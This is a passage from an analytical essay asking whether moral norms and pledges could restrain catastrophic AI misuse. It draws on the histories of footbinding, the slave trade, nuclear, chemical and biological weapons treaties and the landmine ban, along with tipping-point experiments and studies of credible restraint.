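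A numerical example shows how such a trap can open. Let x be the share of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural, and suppose a family's overall benefit is 4x if it binds and 10x − 2 if it does not. Both benefits rise with x, because a bound daughter stands out more as binding becomes rarer, and a daughter with natural feet has more families to marry into as more of them accept her.

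| Share of families not binding | Benefit of binding | Benefit of not binding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −2 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0 |
| 33% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 100% | 4 | 8 |

When every family binds its daughters' feet, a family that stops alone does worse. But if a fifth of families stop together and let their children marry one another, they do as well as they did when everyone was binding. Until a third of families have stopped, each member of the group could still do slightly better by going back to binding, so the group needs some way to keep its members from doing so. Once a third have stopped, every other family gains by stopping too, and the custom collapses without further effort.

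Reformers campaigned against footbinding with a public pledge. Missionaries, who founded the first society against the practice in 1874, borrowed the idea of a pledge from American campaigners against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Breaking the promise would have damaged the family's honour. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members.

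The societies also taught people that the rest of the world did not bind girls' feet, and explained the advantages of natural feet. If this education adds half a point to the benefit of not binding in the example and takes half a point from the benefit of binding, the tipping point falls from 33 to 17 per cent. The share of families who have already pledged, 20 per cent, now exceeds the tipping point, so the rest follow.

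The anthropologist Hill Gates doubts that the anti-footbinding societies deserve the credit for ending the practice. In her interviews, rural women almost never remembered hearing any propaganda against footbinding. She and Laurel Bossen argue in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* that mothers bound their daughters' feet partly to keep them at indoor work such as spinning and weaving, and stopped when cheap factory goods made that work less valuable. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (2012) also challenges the idea that bound feet helped women marry into higher-ranking families. Of the 7,314 rural women in the study, two-thirds did not marry up, and 22 per cent married down.

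That finding weakens Mackie's account of how footbinding spread more than his account of why it lasted, because a family could still fear that its daughter would find no decent husband even if bound feet did nothing to improve her rank. Mackie replies that Gates's data and parts of her theory complement his own, and that she also found that footbinding ended quickly wherever it ended. Still, if factory cloth made binding less worthwhile, the moral campaign had help that campaigners against AI misuse could not expect, because AI is making the dangerous act easier.

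An experiment has since shown that tipping points can occur among real people. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Both earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they did not. Members saw only their own pair's choices and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

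The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. When confederates made up less than a quarter of the group, on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. When they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, most of the group adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

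Centola and colleagues warn that the threshold of a quarter is not universal. In their model, the threshold is lower if people remember fewer past rounds and somewhat higher if they are attached to the old convention. Nobody in the experiment had any moral or emotional reason to prefer one name to another, and there were only ten small groups. So although the experiment is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn a convention, it is weak evidence about how large that minority would have to be in a dispute over dangerous technology. A minority can also overturn a convention without being right. Centola and colleagues point out that governments already pay people to pose as ordinary users and shift the tone of online discussion.

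States may influence one another in a similar way. In their 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle in which campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm. After perhaps a third of all states have adopted it, a "norm cascade" begins, and other governments join to look respectable, even if few of their own citizens demand it. Eventually people take the norm for granted. But a government that joins for its reputation has much less reason to enforce the norm than to sign up to it, as the history of the slave trade shows.

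### Why a secret attack has no tipping point

In Mackie's model, what a family gains from footbinding depends on what other families do. The people in Centola's groups earned money only by matching their partners. Someone who wants to release a pathogen does not need anyone else to do the same. If the share of people who would never do such a thing rose from 99 to 99.9 per cent, this person's reasons would stay the same.

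Duellists and parents who bound their daughters' feet also acted where others could see them. A duel needed an opponent and witnesses, and any prospective mother-in-law could find out whether a girl's feet were bound. Condemnation could therefore affect them immediately. Someone preparing an attack alone, with an AI model running at home, can avoid condemnation until it is too late to prevent the attack.

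A group can tip to a new norm without every member adopting it. In some of the experimental groups that tipped, up to 28 per cent of the members had not adopted the new name when the experiment ended. Such holdouts hardly matter for a naming convention, but they are the source of the risk in a Type-1 danger, where a few individuals can cause mass destruction.

This model of norm change fits some other acts much better. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous AI model does so openly, so employees and suppliers can shun it in the way Miller described. Public pledges could help for the same reason they helped in China. Each developer would know that it was not giving up an advantage alone.

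### Who still breaks norms that nearly everyone accepts

*Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (ILO, Walk Free and IOM, 2022), the latest worldwide estimate, put the number of people in modern slavery on any given day in 2021 at 49.6 million, or nearly one in every 150 people. Of these, 27.6 million were in forced labour, meaning work that they had not freely agreed to do and that someone demanded under threat of a penalty. Another 22 million were in forced marriages. Walk Free's *Global findings* still gives this total.

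The figures come from 68 national household surveys of forced labour, 75 of forced marriage, and case records of people whom aid organizations had helped. They show that coercion on a vast scale has survived the abolition of slavery, but they are weaker evidence that it is growing. Forced labour rose from 3.4 to 3.5 per thousand people between 2016 and 2021, which differences in the data could explain. Because the estimates count victims, they do not show how many people coerce others.

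Not every case involves someone knowingly defying a norm, either. Among people who described how their forced marriage came about, 73 per cent said their parents had forced them and 16 per cent named other relatives. Many of those parents probably thought they were doing their duty. Governments imposed 3.9 million of the cases of forced labour, more than half of them by abusing compulsory prison work. Private employers who withhold wages to keep workers from leaving are a closer parallel to people who would misuse AI, because most of them presumably know that others would condemn them and do it anyway for the money.

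Female genital cutting also combines local approval with private doubt. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, estimated in 2024 that more than 230 million living girls and women had undergone it, 30 million more than it had estimated eight years earlier. This total is a poor measure of what parents are doing now, because it includes women whose families had them cut fifty years ago and grows with the population of the countries where the practice is common. The share of young girls who are cut would be a better measure of progress. UNICEF also found that about two-thirds of people in the practising countries of Africa and the Middle East opposed the practice, so the gap that Mackie noticed among Somali students still exists.

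Child sexual abuse material is a harder test of how much a norm can prevent, because almost everyone in every country abhors it, and people who possess it risk prison and disgrace. In 2024 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such cases, received 20.5 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation, nearly all from online companies. Reports greatly outnumber offenders. Facebook found that copies of six videos made up more than half of the material it reported in two months of 2020, and that some users had shared such material out of outrage. But reports also miss material, because companies detect little of what is sent in encrypted messages.

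If only one report in a thousand came from a separate, deliberate offender, that would still be 20,500 people in a year, or about one in 270,000 of the world's 5.5 billion internet users. This is nearly four times the one-in-a-million rate that Bostrom used for people whom nothing would deter from mass destruction. Wanting these images is very different from wanting to kill millions, so one rate can't be used to estimate the other. But this crime persists even though condemnation of it could hardly be stronger, which is evidence that condemnation alone won't bring a secret crime down to zero.

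Outside the small set of acts that everyone abhors, countries agree less about morality than they used to. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed World Values Survey data from 76 countries and found that national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, chiefly between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Growing wealth and trade did not make all countries converge on the views of those that changed first.

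These results concern matters such as homosexuality and obedience in children, and do not suggest that countries are coming to disagree about mass murder. They are more relevant to newer and more contested norms, such as one against publishing powerful models. A country trying to catch up with American companies has its own reasons to allow open release, so a stigma that takes hold in San Francisco and London may not spread further.

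### How much force abolition needed

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best-documented attempt to spread a moral norm to countries that did not share it. Before 1807, British ships carried about half of all slaves taken across the Atlantic. The campaigners expected other nations to follow once Britain withdrew, but they were soon disappointed. By 1814, smuggling had made even Britain's own ban look like a "paper tiger", according to *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline* (2025). Parliament had already made importing slaves punishable by fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in 1824 it classed slave trading as piracy.

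Other countries formally turned against the slave trade fairly quickly. The United States banned slave imports in 1808, and between 1815 and 1826 France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil all agreed in principle to end the trade. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) describes the agreements that followed as one of the first international treaty regimes, which members meant to enforce by military means if necessary. Yet slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850. Most governments would not let the Royal Navy search their ships, so slavers could escape by flying another country's flag, often the American one.

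In 1846 Parliament removed the extra duty on foreign sugar, and growers in Brazil and Cuba bought more slaves to meet British demand. By the late 1840s, slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, only slightly fewer than at the peak of the trade in the 1780s. Britain had banned the trade forty years earlier and had voted to free its own slaves more than a decade earlier.

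The navy responded by increasing its patrols off West Africa from fewer than ten ships before 1835 to about thirty from 1844. At its height, the campaign occupied more than 14 per cent of the fleet, according to research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, summarized in Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. The Conversation puts the number freed at nearly 200,000, but also estimates that slavers took 3.2 million people from West Africa between 1808 and 1863, so on either figure the navy rescued only about one in twenty.

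Threatening the governments that allowed the slave trade worked better than patrolling the ocean. In June 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and attacked the places on shore where traders held slaves. By September, Brazil had agreed to enforce its ban. Ships under the Brazilian and Portuguese flags had been making nearly 80 per cent of the voyages, so Brazil's decision achieved more than decades of patrols. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure.

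Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the slave trade, while Gwee and Tan found that the patrols were at best modestly successful. Both can be right because Kaufmann and Pape also count Britain's coercion of Brazil and Cuba. France is the main exception to abolition through British force. It freed its colonial slaves in 1848 after a revolution at home, and British searches of French ships had mostly caused resentment.

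Moral conviction was still essential, because without it Britain would not have used force. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mainly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape estimate that it cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, which makes it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. The diplomatic, legal and naval work cost only about 0.05 per cent of national income. Nearly all the rest was the cost of giving up the slave trade and slave labour, including lost exports and more expensive sugar.

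A minority insisted on paying this price. Kaufmann and Pape trace most of the pressure to Protestants outside the Church of England, who made up about 21 per cent of voters after the electoral reform of 1832. Elections were close enough that both main parties needed their votes, so governments of both parties kept the navy at work. Their share of voters was close to the tipping point in Centola's experiment, but this is a coincidence, because they did not have to convert everyone else.

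In this case, moral change made one country willing to pay for enforcement against others, but it did not replace enforcement. Something similar could happen with AI if public revulsion at a near-disaster led a powerful state to force others to control their developers. Advocates of voluntary moral change have a very different future in mind.

The other reforms needed less force, and it mattered whether opinion or the law changed first. China's Manchu rulers banned footbinding in 1665 and again in 1847, and people ignored both bans. The ban of 1912 succeeded in many places because leading Chinese opinion had by then turned against the practice. In Taiwan the state took the lead. According to the Taipei Times (2019), the Japanese colonial authorities stepped up their efforts to eradicate footbinding in the 1910s and prohibited it in 1915. The share of adult women there with bound feet fell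 from about 68 per cent in 1905 to 11 per cent in 1920. The US Supreme Court followed opinion to some extent when it legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, since most Americans already supported it.

### Reform in decades, AI in months

The fastest change in the table took 15 years, and it was a change in what people told pollsters. If the best open-weight models continue to trail the best hosted ones by four to seven months, they will match today's best hosted models within that time, and 15 years is 26 to 45 times as long. In the British government's tests, AI models went from completing none of the expert-level hacking exercises to completing most of them in about a year. None of the reforms described here moved that fast, and the campaigns against slavery and footbinding ran for a decade or more before they achieved much.

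Advocates of moral change can fairly reply that nearly everyone already condemns mass killing, so reformers only have to persuade people that certain new acts, such as publishing a model that can help make a pandemic pathogen, deserve the same condemnation. A few dozen developers could also agree on a pledge in a week, whereas the societies against footbinding had to recruit hundreds of thousands of families.

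However, a pledge among developers has to be more complete than the ones in China, because one developer in ten could undo the restraint of the other nine by publishing a single model. A family that kept binding feet after nine in ten had stopped could injure only its own daughters, and it soon had trouble finding them husbands.

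## Whether norms have kept states from terrible weapons

A pledge among AI developers would resemble an arms treaty more than the campaign against footbinding, because the parties are few and powerful and each might gain by cheating while the others comply. States have made such promises about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and about landmines, some with inspectors and others relying largely on good faith.

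A norm about a weapon can forbid using it, possessing it or helping someone else obtain it. Governments often accept some of these norms but not others. France has never used nuclear weapons in war and doesn't sell them, but it sees nothing shameful in owning them.

Governments also hold back from using weapons for reasons other than morality. They may fear retaliation, doubt that the weapon is useful or be unable to get the ingredients. A weapon's long absence from war is therefore weak evidence for a norm until someone has examined these other reasons.

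### Why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945

The usual explanation for why no state has used nuclear weapons since 1945 is deterrence, because a government that fires one expects one in return. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), called this explanation wrong or incomplete. She accepted that luck had played a part, but argued that so had a taboo, a norm so strong that people hardly consider breaking it. In a later article, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, she wrote that the use of nuclear weapons had become "practically unthinkable", and credited this partly to the worldwide movement against them.

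Tannenwald's best evidence comes from conflicts in which the other side could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. According to *Norms and Deterrence*, which she wrote with Richard Price, a scholar of the chemical weapons taboo, the United States had a virtual monopoly on nuclear weapons for about ten years. During that time it faced crises in Berlin, Korea, the Taiwan Strait and Indochina. Its conventional forces looked weak and its strategy relied more and more on nuclear weapons, yet it never used one in these crises. In 1991 it effectively ruled out using them against Iraq, which had none, although a small one might have worked well in the desert.

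At first, most Americans approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which did less damage than the firestorms in Tokyo a few months earlier. The stigma against the bomb grew after the invention of the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and then spread to every nuclear weapon, however small. Fear of destruction alone doesn't explain why people treat a small nuclear weapon differently from an equally powerful conventional one.

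There are good reasons to doubt that a taboo explains this restraint. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949 and could have answered an American nuclear attack in Korea by invading Western Europe. In the early years, the United States had few bombs to spare and few suitable targets. Sceptics also say that America's vital interests were never at stake in these crises, so the taboo never faced a hard test. Price and Tannenwald answer that American leaders considered using nuclear weapons over lesser interests, and that doing so would now seem outrageous. They also grant that shortages, doubts about military value and chance explain some of the restraint.

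Some motives fit both explanations. A president who has no objection to a nuclear strike may still refuse to order one because allied governments would be appalled. He is responding both to a norm that other people hold and to the consequences of offending them.

### What Americans say they would do

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested the taboo on the American public in their 2013 article *Atomic Aversion*. People read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb, and chose between destroying it with nuclear or conventional weapons. Both strikes would kill the same number of civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the researchers varied the chance for the conventional one:

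| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Share preferring the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 19% |
| 70% | about 39% |
| 45% | about 51% |

If people had regarded using nuclear weapons as unthinkable, few should have changed their minds when nuclear weapons offered a better chance of success. Most of those who held back when the two weapons worked equally well seem to have had a preference against nuclear weapons that they would give up for a large enough military advantage.

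Sagan and Valentino then gave a harsher choice to a representative sample of Americans in a July 2015 survey. In the scenario, Iran had attacked an American warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops on to Tehran, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrendering. According to the summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56 per cent preferred the bombing to the invasion when it was nuclear and would kill 100,000 civilians. In a different group, who read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred the bombing.

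The 11-percentage-point gap roughly measures how much the word "nuclear" mattered. It is small compared with the share of people in each group, more than half, who were willing to kill 100,000 civilians on purpose.

A third group considered a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) reports that 60 per cent of Americans would approve, which Sagan called the study's most shocking finding. But approving of a decision the president has already made is easier than choosing it. The number of deaths also made some difference, since Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that this was the one strike people liked less than the invasion. The researchers also offered some people a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figurehead. Of these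 people, 41.1 per cent took the deal, but 40.3 per cent still chose to kill 100,000 people with a nuclear weapon.

A newer version of the experiment varied how many American soldiers a nuclear strike would save. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveyed 2,957 American adults in 2024. When the only stated drawback of continuing the war was political, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. Support rose to 50 per cent when the strike would save 40,000 soldiers. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

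The psychologists also scored people on eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. The most punitive third or so were almost five times as likely as the least punitive to choose a nuclear strike. Among people who had first considered only the deadlier nuclear strike, overall support for going nuclear rose once they could choose the one that would kill 100,000.

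This sample of volunteers was better educated than average and had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so its percentages don't show a trend since 2015. In both studies Iran started the war and could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Lawfare describes similar surveys in the United States and India, in which 37 to 54 per cent supported nuclear use, also against targets without nuclear weapons. Survey respondents also know that the war is hypothetical and nobody will die.

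Tannenwald could answer that the taboo has to restrain presidents, generals and allied governments, and surveys of the public don't measure what those people think. That is a fair defence of her account of the Cold War, but it is less helpful to anyone hoping that moral norms will prevent catastrophic misuse of AI, because many members of the public may have the means to cause a catastrophe. The surveys suggest that many people's objection to killing 100,000 strangers depends on who the strangers are and what their country has done, although backing a government's strike in wartime is very different from wanting to commit mass murder oneself.

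### How possession stayed rare

The taboo is against using nuclear weapons. Governments that have them are not ashamed of it, and *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that they have continued to resist disarmament commitments while spending more on their arsenals. Something other than the taboo must explain why so few other countries have acquired them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers, but there are only nine today.

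Few countries have nuclear weapons, in large part because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce and making either requires large, expensive facilities. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, all members except the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors measure a country's nuclear material, compare the result with its records, and use seals and cameras to see whether anyone has moved the material between visits.

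Export controls make it harder to build such facilities. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions on the sale of nuclear equipment. This is a norm against helping others build nuclear weapons, but governments enforce it with licences, customs officers and criminal penalties.

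Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have failed more than once. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's bomb, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Only after the 1991 Gulf War did inspectors find that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA then gained wider powers, in countries that agreed, to visit undeclared sites and test for traces of nuclear material. In 1992, inspectors' measurements in North Korea showed that the country had probably made more plutonium than it admitted, but nobody managed to stop it, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

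Alliances helped keep some states from building nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend South Korea and Taiwan, and pressed both to abandon weapons programmes when it discovered them. The norm set by the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped too, by making the bomb seem less like an ordinary mark of a modern state. No one can say how much each contributed. But a country that no longer felt morally bound by the treaty would still have to obtain nuclear material undetected.

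### Chemical weapons before and after inspections

The norm against chemical weapons began before any army had them, when governments at the Hague in 1899 banned shells designed to spread asphyxiating gases. Price argues that such accidents of history mattered a great deal, because gas arrived with a special status that explosives never had. The ban did not stop Germany from releasing chlorine at Ypres in 1915, and the other major powers soon used gas as well.

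The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep them, and many reserved the right to reply in kind. In the Second World War, the great powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it against one another. Historians generally attribute this restraint to threats of retaliation, governments' abhorrence of gas, and armies' lack of preparation to use it. Price and Tannenwald argue that abhorrence partly explains the other two. In their view, armies were unprepared because gas had never become a normal weapon. They also note that both sides bombed cities with incendiaries despite the certainty of retaliation, so their greater fear of retaliation with gas needs explaining.

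The American decision not to use gas in the Pacific supports Price and Tannenwald's case. Japanese troops were dug into caves and tunnels, where gas would have been extremely effective, and Japan was in no position to retaliate in kind. Price and Tannenwald also list later wars in which neither side used chemical weapons even though there was no threat of retaliation, including Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. Their inclusion of the Soviet war in Afghanistan is more doubtful, since the American government accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons there.

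The wars in which states did use gas are better evidence for deterrence. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan in China, Egypt in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. None of the victims could retaliate on the same scale when the attacks began. Italy and Iraq had both joined the Geneva Protocol, and neither faced serious consequences for breaking it. Defenders of the taboo may well be right that European governments cared less about victims outside Europe, but a norm that protects only some people is a poor model for preventing mass murder.

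The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans possession of chemical weapons as well as their use, and forbids helping anyone acquire them. Members declare their stocks and factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations and watch the weapons being destroyed. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many of the ingredients have civilian uses. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the more than 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

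Syria is the hardest case for the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was not a member in August 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, and Russia helped negotiate a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But the government kept some. In April 2017 it used sarin again in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held it responsible. Russia then vetoed the renewal of their joint investigation. In 2021 the OPCW's members imposed a mild penalty, suspending Syria's voting rights.

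Inspections therefore removed most of the arsenal, and investigators could publicly identify who had used the rest, but neither stopped the attacks. Even good inspectors struggle to find small amounts. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile under supervision in September 2017. Six months later, somebody poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Russian-developed nerve agent, a few grams of which could have killed many people. The British government blamed Russian military intelligence.

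### Biological weapons: a norm without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the closest thing to a test of what a nearly universal norm can do without monitoring. It forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Nearly 190 states now belong, and no government openly defends having such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

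The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of the three states that formally looked after it. Around the time it ratified the convention, it greatly expanded its own weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its staff worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, even as doctors were eradicating smallpox elsewhere.

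In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to inspect the site, and some respected scientists found the official story believable. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak, and outside researchers then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet Union had violated the convention for almost the whole time it had been a member.

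Biopreparat's record also weakens the hope that attackers will be unable to find helpers. For about fifteen years it recruited the microbiologists, engineers, technicians and guards it needed, many of them doctors by training. Many employees were not told the purpose of the work, and anyone who talked risked prison. Others thought the work was justified. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues were sure the Americans had a secret programme too. Private conspirators could not threaten one another with the KGB, so they would find it harder to keep people quiet, but they would also need far fewer people.

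Defenders of the convention point to the countries that did not pursue biological weapons. In the 1990s American officials usually counted about a dozen states with suspected programmes, including some that had not joined the convention. More than nine in ten governments therefore had no known programme, although many had microbiologists and fermentation equipment good enough to start one. The United States had given up its own weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it. Even the Soviet Union implicitly acknowledged the norm by hiding its programme, and secrecy made the weapons harder to test and to use as a threat.

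Most governments had little reason to want biological weapons in the first place. The weapons act slowly and depend on the weather, and a contagious one can spread back to the country that released it. States with nuclear weapons already had a more reliable way to threaten an enemy. The norm against biological weapons may deserve much of the credit for the absence of a biological arms race, or it may mostly have forbidden weapons that few generals wanted.

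Keeping nine in ten states away from a weapon is a very good result if the aim is to stop it from becoming a normal part of every army, but it isn't nearly good enough if one pathogen could kill billions. Counting violators also understates how badly the norm failed, because the worst violator was one of the two most capable states in the world.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would not catch violators but might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own defensive research. The first objection has some merit. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count barrels of nerve agent, but a vaccine laboratory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons laboratory, and a scientist can grow a large amount of bacteria from one vial. An AI model would be just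 as hard to inspect, since anyone with a copy can make more.

### Landmines, and how a norm weakens

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Members must never use, make, keep or transfer these mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and should clear mined land within ten. The treaty has no standing body of inspectors. Members report on their own compliance, and campaigners check it in an annual report, the Landmine Monitor.

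For a long time the Ottawa Treaty worked fairly well. By 2026, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years even the main holdouts largely avoided laying new mines. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production and a virtual end to transfers between countries. The norm against supplying mines to other countries therefore extended beyond the treaty's members.

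Then Russia invaded Ukraine and used mines extensively. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026, all citing the threat from Russia. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine, which is still a member, announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ends. Landmine Monitor (2025) considers this unlawful, and the United Nations reported signs that Ukraine had used new mines in 2024 and 2025. The norm against transferring mines also weakened when the United States decided in November 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines. Survivors of mine explosions protested against the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

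Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Many of the victims will have stepped on mines laid years ago, so the figure is a poor measure of how much the norm has weakened. The five departures are better evidence, because the states that left were prosperous democracies with strong legal traditions, and they kept the norm until they thought it might make them lose a war.

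Their departure may not destroy the treaty, which still has 162 members and which the five left by following its withdrawal procedure. Countries that have destroyed their mines also have to buy or make new ones, which takes time and money and is hard to hide, so physical disarmament can outlast the moral commitment that produced it. A developer that promises not to release an AI model faces no such obstacle, because it still has the weights and can publish them the day it changes its mind.

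### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A state's restraint reassures a rival only if the rival believes it is real and will last. After President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States publicly destroyed its stocks and turned part of its main weapons laboratory over to cancer research, but the Soviet Union still didn't believe that it had given the weapons up.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which the United States is about to gain AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other states. Rivals might attack first to prevent this, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could try to reassure them by promising never to use AI that way. Like the Geneva Protocol, this promise would ban use but not possession, and it would have the same weakness, because other states could see that the United States had the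 weapon but not whether it intended to use it.

One way to make a promise credible is to attach a penalty to breaking it. A president could make the promise publicly, for example, and look dishonest if the government broke it. The penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain by cheating. If a government would lose 10 units of reputation by breaking the promise and gain a benefit worth 5, a rival can trust the promise. If AI later raises the benefit to 1,000, the same penalty is too small to deter cheating. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for deceiving a foreign enemy to the country's advantage.

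A second difficulty is the type shift problem. The people who make a promise may be sincere, but others will eventually replace them, and power may change those who stay. The five countries that left the landmine treaty, for example, were probably sincere when they joined. If a government willing to break the promise has a 5 per cent chance of taking power each year, the chance that one will take power within ten years is about 40 per cent.

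Patell and Guest put more faith in what they call foreclosure guarantees, actions that would make it very hard or impossible for the United States to carry out the threat. Destroying a stockpile in front of inspectors is an older example. They admit that some of the mechanisms they have in mind for AI depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. But partial reassurance may still persuade rivals that starting a war would be worse than accepting an uncertain guarantee, because they will also be unsure whether such a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States is about to get it.

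### Comparing the cases

| Weapon | Norm | Enforcement | Use | Possession | Main violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Disputed taboo on use; treaty ban on acquisition for most states | Retaliation, inspections, export controls, alliances | None in war since 1945 | Nine states | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea |
| Chemical, 1925–1997 | Ban on use in war | Mainly retaliation | Ethiopia, China, Yemen, Iran and Iraq | Legal, with large stockpiles | Italy and Iraq, among others |
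| Chemical, since 1997 | Ban on use, possession and assistance | Inspections and sanctions | Syria; the Salisbury poisoning | Declared stockpiles destroyed | Syria and, according to Britain, Russia |
| Biological, since 1975 | Ban on possession and assistance, added to the 1925 ban on use | No inspectors | No confirmed large-scale use | Secret programmes | Soviet Union |
| Landmines, since 1999 | Ban on use, possession and transfer for members | Self-reporting and outside monitors | Mainly by non-members, including Russia and Myanmar | More than 55 million mines destroyed | Ukraine's "suspension"; the five exits were lawful |

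The chemical treaty got inspectors and the biological one did not, but comparing their rows does not isolate the effect of inspections, because governments chose which weapons to inspect. They accepted chemical inspections at the end of the Cold War, when many armies had lost interest in gas, and inspectors can find a chemical stockpile more easily than a culture of anthrax. Chemical disarmament might have gone fairly well even with weaker inspections, and biological inspections might have missed a lot.

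The table also makes norms that nobody monitors look more effective than they are. Syria's violations are well documented partly because inspectors had a mandate to investigate them, whereas the world learned the scale of the Soviet programme from defectors. If another member of the Biological Weapons Convention has a well-hidden programme today, the table lists it as complying. The American government has for years accused Russia and North Korea of having such programmes, and the convention gives nobody the power to check.

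The evidence shows that norms do not stop every state from building terrible weapons. Almost every state condemned biological weapons, yet one of the most powerful secretly built an enormous arsenal of them. The norms may still have restrained other countries, but nobody knows how many more would have built such weapons without them.

The monitoring that accompanied these norms was also much narrower than Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. The IAEA and the OPCW inspect reactors, factories and stockpiles, and do not monitor most people. They can limit themselves to these sites because a nuclear bomb or a chemical arsenal requires materials that inspectors can measure. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the chips used for training, and inspecting those would not help once a model's weights were public.

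## Whether scientists and companies have held back dangerous work

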